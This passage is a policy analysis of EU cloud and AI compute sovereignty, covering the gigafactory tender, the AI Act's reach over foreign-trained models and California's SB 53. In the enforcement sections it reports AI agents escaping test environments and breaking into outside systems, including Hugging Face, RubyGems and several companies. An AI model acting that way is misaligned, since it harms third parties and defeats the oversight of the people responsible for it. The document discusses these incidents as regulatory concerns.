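The main argument for the Act is that a foreign government could interrupt essential services. The sanctions on the International Criminal Court showed that the US government was willing to have American companies cut off people in Europe. Some of those companies now offer "sovereign" versions of their cloud services, but the European Commission considers them inadequate because the parent company remains subject to foreign law. A single European standard would also mean that providers don't have to meet a different one in each country.

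Supporters also hope that public contracts will help European providers grow. In *Cloud AI Development Act*, the German digital industry association Bitkom welcomes the proposal but wants the levels to reflect how sensitive each use is and to stay open to trusted partners. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) finds that several European groups support the proposal, while most of those who call it discriminatory are from outside the EU.

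One of those critics is the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies. Writing for the association in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, Peters (2026) warns that the Act would divide the market. Industry groups from the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia have asked EU governments to revise the Act.

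Other critics think the Act would change too little. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a 2026 report by Irion and Zuzanna Warso for the think tank Open Future, concludes that the Act is more likely to preserve the status quo. Irion and Warso object that the Commission treats dependence on foreign providers as an information security problem, when public purchasing could be used to build up an open European alternative.

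The Commission's estimates give some support to this second group. About 70% of contracts would need only level 1, and American companies' European subsidiaries already seem to meet most of its requirements. About a tenth would need level 3 or 4, which would exclude American companies unless the Commission approved the United States. OVH has estimated that to reach a competitive size, it needs 15% of Europe's public-sector purchases to be closed to foreign competitors. The reserved share looks too small by that standard, though the two percentages may not measure quite the same thing.

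To qualify for level 2, an American company would have to show that it could prevent access under the CLOUD Act and keep its service running despite American sanctions. If auditors accept technical measures, such as encryption with keys that only the customer holds, American companies could still compete for about 90% of contracts. If auditors conclude that no company can promise to disobey its own government, the figure falls to about 70%.

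Exceptions could reduce the effect further. In 2023 the French data protection authority and courts accepted that only Microsoft could run the country's Health Data Hub, a store of residents' health records. France has since decided to move it to a French provider, so the lack of an alternative may not last. But a public body that doesn't want to move its data has a reason to argue that no other provider is good enough.

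### What the Act doesn't cover

The assurance levels wouldn't affect private AI training. A French developer could train a model on Amazon's chips in Ireland, and an American developer could rent the whole site at Sines. The Act wouldn't require the operator to identify the customer, report the training run or stop it if a regulator asked. The Commission expects some companies in regulated industries to copy the public sector's requirements, but a developer looking for thousands of chips will probably care more about price and availability.

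The Act also excludes AI systems and their underlying models from its definition of a cloud service, though it covers the delivery of those systems over the internet. If a Swedish public agency had been using Fable 5 through a level 3 provider in June, the provider's servers would have stayed on. The agency could still have lost the model, because the Act wouldn't have required Anthropic to keep supplying it.

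Even a level 4 service would in practice run on imported AI chips, so the US government could still stop the operator from buying replacements.

The Act supports AI training rather than supervising it. The Commission could designate "frontier AI priority projects" in which at least three member states pool their computing time to develop advanced models. The EU would have to contribute at least as much computing power as those states, but only if its share of Europe's public supercomputers had enough to spare.

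## The EU's AI gigafactories

The Cloud and AI Development Act is still a proposal, but the EU already has a scheme to support large AI data centres with public money. On 30 July 2026, the EU opened bidding for up to seven *AI gigafactories*, which would cost about €30 billion in total. If the winners build only what the rules require, the seven together will have about 40% of the computing power that Colossus 2 in Memphis has now.

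### Two sizes and two phases

The legal basis for the gigafactories is Regulation 2026/150, which the Council of the EU adopted in January 2026. It made the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together, responsible for them. EuroHPC JU already oversees 19 smaller "AI factories". The most powerful uses the German supercomputer Jupiter and has about 24,000 H100-equivalents. A gigafactory must have at least three to four times as many advanced processors. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) turn this threshold into minimum requirements for two sizes of site.

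| | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Number of gigafactories | 4 | 3 |
| H100-equivalents in phase 1 | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| H100-equivalents in phase 2 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Power in phase 2 | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| EU money in phase 1, each | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money in phase 2, each | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

The specifications require at least 100,000 H100-equivalents of computing power only from the three large gigafactories, and only in phase 2. About 40,000 of Nvidia's B300s would be enough. News reports usually say instead that every gigafactory will have at least 100,000 cutting-edge chips. A large gigafactory can have 75,000 H100-equivalents at its main site and the rest elsewhere, including in another country.

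In phase 1 the seven would have 220,000 H100-equivalents between them, less than half of what Nscale and Microsoft already plan for Sines by September 2027. In phase 2 they would have:

(4 × 75,000) + (3 × 100,000) = 600,000

The Associated Press's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) reports that the new sites will more than double the EU's current computing power. This can only be true if the comparison is with the EU's public AI factories, because the new sites' minimum power requirements add up to 930 MW, less than half of the roughly 2 GW that Europe as a whole is due to have at the end of 2026. Bidders may build more than the minimum, but the EU won't pay them more than the maximum for their size.

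### How the money works

The regulation lets the EU either contribute to the cost of the computing equipment or commit to buying computing time of the same value. The call uses the second option, as Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains. A consortium of companies raises the money and builds the site. Once the site is ready, the EU and the participating countries pay for their computing time in instalments over five years. The consortium can therefore show its lenders a guaranteed income, and taxpayers don't pay if the site never opens.

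The EU's share can't exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and the participating countries must at least match it. EuroHPC JU estimates that a gigafactory will cost at least €4–5 billion, including the building and other costs that don't count towards the 17%. To get the full €1 billion, a large gigafactory would need to spend this much on computing equipment alone:

€1 billion ÷ 0.17 ≈ €5.9 billion

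A consortium that built only the required minimum would get much less than the maximum. At Epoch AI's rough price of $40,000 each, 40,000 B300s would cost about €1.4 billion. Even if servers, storage and networking doubled that, 17% of the total would be less than €500 million.

About €2 billion of the planned €10 billion in public money is firm, including matching contributions. The EU has committed €1 billion from its current budget, which ends in 2027, and this covers only phase 1. The EU's other €4 billion depends on its next budget, which member states and the European Parliament still have to agree on. Another €20 billion is supposed to come from private investors.

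The firm commitments don't buy much of each site's time. A large gigafactory would get €400 million of public money in phase 1, or €80 million a year. If an hour on one H100 costs €2, for illustration, that buys:

€80 million ÷ €2 = 40 million chip-hours a year

This would keep about 4,600 H100s busy all year, or slightly more than a tenth of the 40,000 in the first phase. The true figure is probably lower, because the public buyers are renting managed platforms and ready-to-use AI services rather than bare chips. At large sites, 60% of their computing time is for the platforms, on which researchers can develop and train models, and 40% is for the services, which are meant mainly for public bodies and small companies. The operator has to find other customers for almost all the remaining capacity.

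### Bids and timetable

Companies seemed very keen at first. A non-binding call in 2025 drew 76 proposals from 16 countries, according to Digital Watch's *Europe prepares formal call for AI Gigafactory projects*. The formal tender was due to close on 12 November 2026, but in October the deadline was moved to 3 December after no bids had come in, as Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reports. The absence of bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, since bidders for large contracts tend to submit at the last moment and still had three weeks before the original deadline.

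On 5 November EuroHPC JU postponed the deadline for medium gigafactories again, to 4 February 2027. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) attributes the delay to member states needing more time to complete their budget procedures and commit money. The deadline for large gigafactories stayed at 3 December. Two days after it passed, the number of bids was still not public.

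At least two groups had prepared to compete. Nokia, Telia, Nscale, the Finnish cloud company Verda and the energy storage company Skeleton plan to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to Stan's *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026). Portugal and Spain have a joint plan centred on Sines. The Portuguese government has approved up to €200 million for computing time, which matches the national contribution a large gigafactory needs in phase 1. It values the wider Portuguese project at about €4 billion, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026).

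EuroHPC JU's governing board chooses the winning bids with help from independent experts and a financial institution, according to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories*. Member states have no role in judging the bids, but they strongly influence where the sites go, because a consortium can't get EU money unless participating countries match it.

EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) schedules selection for early 2027 and the start of operations within 18 months of selection. The sites could therefore open in the second half of 2028, though medium sites may take longer because their deadline is later. Consortia will have up to 12 months to expand once phase 2 funding is available, so full-size gigafactories are unlikely before 2029.

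### How independent would the sites be?

The scheme gives Europe firm control over the sites and fairly firm control over their operators, but not over the chips or the largest customers.

| Layer | What the terms require | What can still be foreign |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | All sites in the EU | – |
| Operator | An EU-controlled coordinator, and staff in the EU for critical work | Other members of the consortium |
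| Chips | Hardware from Europe or like-minded countries | Practically all AI accelerators |
| Customers | Screening of all users | Hyperscalers and their services |

Every consortium needs a coordinator that is controlled by EU companies or citizens and leads the project in practice as well as formally. Staff in the EU must run the hardware and software, and the site's operational data must stay in the EU. Companies from OECD countries outside the EU, including the United States, can join a consortium. For example, the British company Nscale is one of the five partners in the Nordic-Baltic group.

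The chips will be almost entirely American, as Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*. The specifications encourage bidders to introduce European chips by phase 2 but don't require it. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies, according to Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*. The letters might help a consortium compete with richer American buyers for scarce chips, but not if the US government started requiring licences for sales to Europe.

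Under the specifications, a gigafactory should be "immune from extraterritorial interferences", but no operator of American chips can fully achieve that. For example, under the US rule of November 2026, a gigafactory would need the US government's permission to serve a large Chinese customer, even if the European authorities had approved it.

The widest exception is for *anchor customers*, which commit to renting a large part of a site for a long time. Hyperscalers can be anchor customers, and their services "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty". Suppose Microsoft rents half of a gigafactory and sells the computing power to European companies. The consortium would run the building under European rules, but Microsoft would run its own services there. If the US government ordered Microsoft to cut off a customer, it could do so from inside the gigafactory, just as Amazon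 withdrew Fable 5 from its servers in Stockholm.

Europe would still be better off than with a site that Microsoft owned. The consortium would keep the chips if Microsoft left and could rent them to someone else. User screening also has no such exception and applies to the whole site, including the part that a hyperscaler resells. A public oversight body must approve any access agreement with a foreign company that might raise concerns about the EU's security or strategic interests. If the screening works as written, European authorities will know much more about who uses these chips than about who uses ordinary private data centres, and will be able to refuse some foreign customers.

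Open Future objects that the companies most able to make a gigafactory profitable are those whose dominance the EU is trying to reduce. Bidders must present a plan for attracting more European customers over time, but a consortium with a reliable American tenant and a large debt will have little reason to do so quickly.

### What one gigafactory could train

A large gigafactory would be powerful enough for a very large training run. With 100,000 H100-equivalents at 40% of their peak speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, would take:

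10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

Even the phase 1 sites could complete the training run within the two to four months that leading runs usually take. A large site with 40,000 H100-equivalents would need 72 days, and a medium one with 25,000 would need 116.

Models of that size can be among the best in the world. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. One large gigafactory would therefore have enough raw computing power to do the final training of most of Anthropic's 2026 models in under a month each.

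The cost of such a run isn't prohibitive either. It would take about 70 million H100-hours, which would cost €140 million at €2 an hour. The 40 million chip-hours a year bought with public money at a large phase 1 site would cover one run in 21 months, if nobody else used the publicly funded time. Public authorities can ask for a large undivided block of chips to train a major model, but the operator only has to make its best effort to provide one.

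A developer also needs to know how to use those 29 days well. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in models' abilities, but called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. At the end of 2025, before it trained most of its 2026 models, Anthropic probably had the equivalent of at least a million H100s, at least ten times the minimum for a large gigafactory.

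If a developer uses a tenth of its compute for the final training run and the rest for experiments, testing and generating training data, a model with a final run of 10^26 FLOP would need 10^27 FLOP in total. That would occupy an entire large gigafactory for about 290 days. Its American competitors would be developing their next models during those ten months. The developer would also need chips to serve the finished model.

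A developer following the leaders can use less computing power, as Moonshot has, because it can learn from published research and skip many experiments that others have already done. A European developer could do the same, and a gigafactory would provide enough chips in one place. But Europe would still need researchers who can train a competitive model and investors willing to pay for several attempts. The scheme funds computing time and leaves most of the recruitment and investment to the market.

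### Proposals for a larger share

Even if built as planned, the gigafactories will hardly change Europe's share of world compute, which is now 3% to 5%. Their minimum of 930 MW would be about 0.25% of the 370 GW that Europe 2031 forecasts for the world in 2031. Several proposals are much more ambitious.

RAND Europe has proposed that Europe set its targets as a share of world capacity and create special compute zones for large data centres. Such a target would stay relevant for longer than a fixed number of chips because it adjusts for world growth. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would have been enormous in 2023, but is small compared with the biggest American sites in 2026 and will look smaller still in 2029. A share also shows how much Europe must build just to keep up. To have 5% of the forecast world total in 2031, it would need 18.5 GW, more than nine times what it is due to have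 at the end of 2026. Special zones could speed up permits and access to power, which public money alone does little to accelerate. The Cloud and AI Development Act's acceleration zones are a similar idea.

In the optimistic scenario of *Europe 2031*, Europe reaches 15%. If the world total were the same as in the default forecast, that would be about 55 GW, compared with almost 21 GW on current policies. EuroHPC JU's minimum estimate of €4–5 billion for 120 to 150 MW works out at about €33 billion per gigawatt. At that price, Europe's extra capacity would cost:

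(55 GW − 2 GW) × €33 billion ≈ €1.7 trillion

Private companies would have to pay for nearly all of this, since the gigafactory scheme would have only €10 billion of public money even if the next EU budget provided everything planned. Only American companies are now investing on such a scale. A European share of 15% would therefore probably consist largely of sites that American companies own or rent. Those sites could still give European governments more bargaining power, but they wouldn't make Europe independent.

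A paper from the Carnegie Endowment proposes a coalition of allies instead. Even a very broad coalition would remain far behind if it pooled its data centres, since all countries other than the United States and China together have only about 18% of the world's AI compute. The allies would have much more to offer as suppliers of chips and chipmaking equipment if the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan all joined. Getting them to act together would be difficult, because South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for their defence and sell most of their AI components to American companies.

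### Power, customers and ageing chips

A phase 1 gigafactory needs 15 to 50 MW within 18 months of signing its contract, and the full site needs 120 or 150 MW. In crowded areas such as Dublin and Amsterdam, a new data centre can wait years for a grid connection. Bidders who already have a connection will therefore have a big advantage, which favours places like Sines over regions that would need new power lines. Permits can also cause delays. The president of the Luso-German Chamber of Commerce told a Portuguese newspaper that bureaucracy was his main reservation about investing in Portugal, although he expected the gigafactory to attract many German investors.

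Expensive electricity is a smaller problem than scarce electricity. The European Commission reports that power in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States and China. A 150 MW site running at full power would use about 1.3 million megawatt-hours a year. If, for illustration, a megawatt-hour costs €50 in the United States and €100 to €150 in Europe, the European site would pay an extra €65 million to €130 million a year. A €5 billion investment spread over five years comes to €1 billion a year, so the higher price would add roughly 7% to 13% to that annual cost. This would hurt an operator competing on price but wouldn't by itself make the site unworkable.

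Evidence of strong demand in Germany is mixed. Deutsche Telekom opened an AI data centre in Munich in February 2026, without public money, and has already filled it with customers such as Siemens and Daimler Trucks. According to the Bayerische Staatszeitung, the company is now spending almost €250 million to double the number of chips and bring the site to 20 MW. But its chief executive, Tim Höttges, is reluctant to build an EU gigafactory on the present terms. He thinks the tender promises too little use of the capacity, according to Bernhard in *Ausverkauft*.

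These positions are consistent, because Telekom can expand in Munich step by step as customers sign up, while a gigafactory operator has to promise a much larger site years in advance. A large gigafactory would have to fill seven and a half times as much capacity as the expanded Munich site, and public buyers have firmly committed to only a small part of it. Leasing to hyperscalers is the easiest way to fill the rest. The Commission's assessment, which Open Future cites, found that data-centre companies in Europe often lease new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because it gives them a faster return.

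The chips will also lose value quickly. Bidders must quote prices for the whole contract, which lasts six and a half years, including up to 18 months of construction. If the market price of a given amount of computing fell by 30% a year, it would be about a quarter of its original level after four years:

0.7^4 ≈ 0.24

Public buyers that had agreed to a constant price would by then be paying about four times the market rate. This would benefit the operator, whose other customers could demand lower prices or leave. Building in two phases limits the overpayment, because consortia will buy most of their chips later, when better ones are available. The phase 2 price for the same performance also can't exceed the original offer, but this protects the public only if prices rise.

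The most fundamental objection is that Europe may gain more from using AI than from hosting its training. A carmaker that uses AI to design parts benefits from the model's quality and price, and it matters little to the company whether the developer trained the model in Memphis or Sines. Germany's economy minister, Katherina Reiche, expects the next wave of AI to change how companies make things, and wants Germany to combine AI with its decades of industrial knowledge. On this view, public money might be better spent on training workers, making industrial data usable or helping small companies adopt existing models. Open Future also points out that the EU is betting on a future in which Europeans need very large computing sites, and that building them steers AI development toward that future.

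The objection is stronger against training models in Europe than against having computing capacity there. A company that depends on AI every day needs somewhere to run it, and the June order on Anthropic's models showed that customers can lose access to a foreign supplier overnight. The same chips can train a model one month and run an open-weight model the next, and the public buyers already plan to spend 40% to 50% of their initial computing time on ready-to-use services. But a gigafactory doesn't need 100,000 H100-equivalents in one place to run models. Several sites the size of Telekom's in Munich could do much of the same work and would be easier to connect to the grid and fill with customers.

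## The EU AI Act and models trained elsewhere

Even if all seven gigafactories open on time, developers will do most of the world's AI training outside Europe. The EU tries to govern that training through its AI Act, which applies to any developer that offers a model to Europeans, wherever it trained the model. Since August 2026, the European Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules or take its model off the European market. These powers help the Commission get information and influence how companies release models, but they give it little control over training runs and may not cover models that developers keep for their own use.

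### What a foreign developer has to do

The Act applies to any company that places a *general-purpose AI model* (one that can do many different tasks) on the EU market, wherever the company and its chips are located. A model is on the market once the company supplies it in the EU as part of its business, even free of charge. A chatbot that runs entirely in Virginia is therefore covered if the company offers it to people in France.

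The EU amended the Act in July 2026 with a package called the Digital Omnibus. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks every change to the text and shows none to the rule on foreign developers. The package postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or later, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), but enforcement against developers of general-purpose models began on schedule.

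Suppose Anthropic trains a new model on Amazon's chips in Indiana and wants to sell it in Germany. Anthropic first needs an authorised representative, a person or company in the EU with a written mandate to deal with the authorities on its behalf. It also has to write technical documentation that includes the training compute, training time and energy used, and give it to the Commission on request. Finally, it needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the model's training data.

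If the model poses *systemic risk*, Anthropic must also test it, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. Systemic risk covers large-scale harms, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and loss of human control over the model. The company must also protect the model and its "physical infrastructure" against cyberattacks, so an EU law sets a security standard for a data centre in Indiana. This duty falls on Anthropic as the developer, not on Amazon, which owns the building.

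### The threshold in chips and days

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will, according to the summary of the European Commission's *Article 52*. The developer can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk despite the compute. The Commission can also designate a model that its developer hasn't reported, according to the text published by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

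At 40% of their peak speed, 2,000 chips of the H100 class would reach the threshold in about five months:

10^25 ÷ (2,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 12.5 million seconds ≈ 145 days

With 100,000 chips, it would take three days:

10^25 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 250,000 seconds ≈ 3 days

European developers can also pass this threshold. The German supercomputer Jupiter, with about 24,000 H100-equivalents, would need 12 days to reach it. At €2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about €14 million in each case. Epoch AI estimates that the French developer Mistral passed the threshold in 2024 with Mistral Large 2. A European start-up that passes it has the same duties as OpenAI but far fewer people to carry them out.

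The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Raising it to 10^26 FLOP would exempt most smaller developers from the presumption, but if Kaplan's figures are right, it would also exempt most of the Claude models of 2026. Better algorithms keep increasing what a developer can do with 10^25 FLOP, which is an argument for keeping the current threshold.

A fast training run can finish well before the two-week deadline for notification. If the two weeks began on the first day of training, a developer with 100,000 chips could finish 11 days before it had to notify anyone. The Commission's guidelines address this by asking developers to estimate their compute before they start. A company that has reserved the chips and planned the run already knows that it will exceed the threshold.

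### The Commission's powers

Within the Commission, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has had four main powers.

| Power | What it means for a model trained in the United States |
|---|---|
| Request information | The developer must hand over documents, such as its compute records |
| Evaluate the model | The developer must give the Commission's testers access |
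| Require measures | The developer must reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU |
| Impose fines | The developer pays up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, refusing a request for information is itself punishable. The Commission can therefore penalise an uncooperative developer without proving that its model is dangerous. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) states the maximum fine.

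Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can ask for access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure in order to test it. It can ask for everything that the developer's own employees can see. It can also make the developer switch off any logs that would record what the testers are doing, because a company that knew the tests could prepare its model for them.

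In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it needs initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act and a risk of serious damage, for instance to people's health. A fine takes longer because the Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

### The first four months

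The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks, which it calls "technical compliance dialogues", and to use its formal powers only if those fail. But it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it got the power to do so. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, cites a report that there were more than 30 recipients. The questions covered security, testing by outsiders and how developers monitor the use of their models. The Commission separately pursued companies that hadn't published a summary of their training data.

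By then several American models had broken out of tests. In July an OpenAI agent, a model that can carry out tasks on its own, escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. In September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had got into three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, after guessing their login details.

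The Commission responded with a public warning on 11 September, when its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told developers to get their house in order and said that "in extreme cases" it could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had never before mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents. In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but according to Constantin's summary (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

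By early December, no compulsory evaluation, fine or recall had been reported. Four months is a short time for a regulator, and the requests may lead to stronger measures. But the AI Office has few people for the work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

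The incidents also showed how much the Commission depends on developers to report their own failures. It has admitted that OpenAI never filed a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. According to the Chinese business news site Yicai, Brando Benifei, who negotiated the Act for the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post.

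### What the Commission can't do from Brussels

The regulation on testing gives officials access only through the developer, which has to open its systems to the testers. It doesn't let them enter a data centre in Indiana. If Anthropic refused access, the Commission could fine it but couldn't send the police to seize a server. An American court might not help either, because it isn't obliged to enforce a European regulator's order.

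The Commission would also struggle to check a developer's compute figure on its own. Outsiders rarely know what share of peak speed a run achieved, so 5,000 H100s running for 60 days could have performed anywhere from 5 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The model could be at half the threshold or well above it, and the Commission would need the developer's own records to determine which. The company that rented out the chips could confirm how many were used and for how long, but the Act does not require it to report this.

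The leading models are usually far enough above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP that misstating their training compute by a factor of two makes no difference. The Commission can also fine a company for giving it a false answer. The AI Office has set up a secure channel for whistleblowers, which employees outside Europe can use as easily as those inside it. The greatest uncertainty is about models near the threshold. If one turned out to be dangerous, the Commission could designate it as posing systemic risk because of its abilities, but only after someone had noticed them.

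Stopping a training run in progress is the hardest task. If the Commission thought a developer was training a dangerous model in Memphis, it could demand information and warn that it would keep the finished model off the European market. The developer might then pause, but otherwise the run would continue until the developer, the operator or an American authority stopped it. The Commission would have more help with a run in Portugal, where a national government controls the site and its electricity supply, but that government would still have to act under a law other than the AI Act.

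### Models that never go on sale

A developer can use a powerful model for its own research for months before releasing it, or never release it. Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that, according to OpenAI, the model with the largest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack was for internal use only. Internal use is especially important if developers use such models to build their successors, because the most capable systems may then do much of their work before any customer sees them.

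The Act has two exceptions that could exclude these models. It doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, or to models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Lawyers cited by Constantin think the exception for research covers the tests from which the agents escaped.

The Commission takes a broader view, telling Soares that developers' duties apply from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) shows that the Commission held this view a year earlier. The two positions are compatible if the developer later sells the model, because the Commission can then ask how the company handled the risks during training. They conflict if the developer never intends to sell it. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, whom Soares interviewed, describes the Act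 as product legislation and sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models.

Several arguments support covering them anyway. The exception for testing doesn't extend to tests "in real world conditions", and this test involved Hugging Face's real servers. OpenAI could reply that it meant to run a closed test, and that real-world testing under the Act is something a company plans. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four other readings based on the Act's scope. For example, the Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use in the EU, so it might cover an internal model once engineers in Dublin started working with it. The Act also covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU.

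These last two arguments have a weakness because they concern AI *systems*, the products that companies build around a model, while the duties on systemic risk fall on companies that place a *model* on the market. The Commission's case is strong for an unreleased version of a model already on sale in Europe, but much weaker for a separate research model that only staff in California use. A court may eventually have to decide, and until then a developer that wants to avoid the Act has a reason to keep its most capable models off the European market.

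Even if the Commission won that case, its strongest penalty, withdrawing the model from the European market, would have little effect because the model was never on that market. It could fine the developer or restrict the products that the developer does sell in Europe, if those also broke the rules. A ban on sales wouldn't protect Europeans from another escape, since an agent running in Texas can attack a hospital in Lyon whether or not anyone in France can buy it.

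### Is access to the European market enough?

The argument for relying on market access starts with the EU's 450 million people. Take a developer with a turnover of €50 billion, a fifth of it from the EU:

Maximum fine: €50 billion × 3% = €1.5 billion

Annual sales in the EU: €50 billion × 20% = €10 billion

The developer would lose far more by leaving the EU market than by paying the largest possible fine, so a fine is unlikely to drive it out. A fine of that size also might not change its behaviour, since Anthropic pays almost as much every month to rent chips at Colossus. A ban on sales would hurt the developer much more, and the power to impose one gives the Commission most of its leverage.

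Developers' behaviour so far fits this argument. Most of the relevant developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed the EU's *code of practice*, a voluntary document on how to comply with the Act. Signatories promise to reassess a model's risks after a serious incident and to add safeguards if the risks are no longer acceptable. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both must still comply with the Act, but they have to demonstrate it in some other way.

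European rules can also affect customers elsewhere, because a developer that has tested a model and written a safety plan to comply with them has little reason to abandon that work in other countries. Tech Policy Press published an argument that the EU should build on this by making compliance the easiest option, with tests that regulators in other countries could reuse. Few outside experts are qualified to run such tests, though, and they have no agreed method.

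Companies sometimes delay or withhold AI products in the EU. Apple held back its main AI features for iPhones there until the spring of 2025, citing competition law. Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, barred companies based in the EU from using its multimodal models, which process images as well as text. OpenAI launched its ChatGPT agent in July 2025 but didn't offer it in the EU until some weeks later. Most such delays have been short, and privacy or competition law was often a more likely cause than the AI Act. Still, they show that a company can do without European customers for a while, which weakens the threat of a brief suspension.

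Limited releases like those of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 are a greater problem for the Commission. If developers first give their most capable models to a small group of American customers, the Commission may have no European sale to regulate during the months when the risks are least understood. However, the EU's cybersecurity agency was offered access to an earlier Mythos model, according to the news agency Agence Europe.

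A ban would also cut European companies off from OpenAI's best model. The Commission objected in June when the US government's order did much the same with Fable 5, and this time the Commission itself would be responsible. It would probably need evidence of a serious danger before it imposed a ban, and developers know this. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin, quoted by Soares, says developers could also avoid a ban by announcing that they have shut down the offending model and moved to a new one, which would force the Commission to start again.

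In August 2025 President Trump threatened higher tariffs and restrictions on exports of American chips against countries whose digital rules or taxes disadvantage American technology companies. That November, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told EU ministers in Brussels that looser digital rules could help them get lower tariffs on steel and aluminium. Both were mainly concerned with taxes and the rules for online platforms, but the threat about chips also matters for the AI Act because Europe has no other source of leading accelerators. If the Commission wanted to ban an American model, it would have to consider that the United States might respond by restricting chip shipments to the Sines data centre or a gigafactory.

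It's hard to tell how much this pressure has achieved. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, but European companies had also asked for that, and the technical standards were late. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models did not change. It has used them to ask questions, which carries little political risk, and has not yet had to choose between enforcing the Act and avoiding a trade dispute.

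Market access gives the EU the least leverage over developers that give their models away. Moonshot has published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and thousands of Europeans may already have copies. The Act's exemptions for open models don't release a developer from the duties on systemic risk. But a recall can't retrieve those copies, and a fine would be difficult to collect from a Chinese company with few assets in Europe. The Commission would have to turn to the European companies that offer the model to customers. Its guidelines already take a similar approach to models such as Llama 4. If a developer clearly excludes the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there takes over the developer's duties.

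### California's law and Britain's proposal

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so the state can regulate them regardless of what they sell there. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which the Commission may have no right to demand.

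California's courts can order a company in San Francisco to produce the people and records behind that information. But SB 53 gives the state much weaker powers than the EU has. Officials can't test a model or order its withdrawal, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum fine for the developer with a turnover of €50 billion would be more than a thousand times as high.

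The two laws also cover different models. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models may be above the EU's threshold but below California's. SB 53 also counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI might therefore have had no duty to report the Hugging Face attack as a loss of control, although a separate provision covers models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways.

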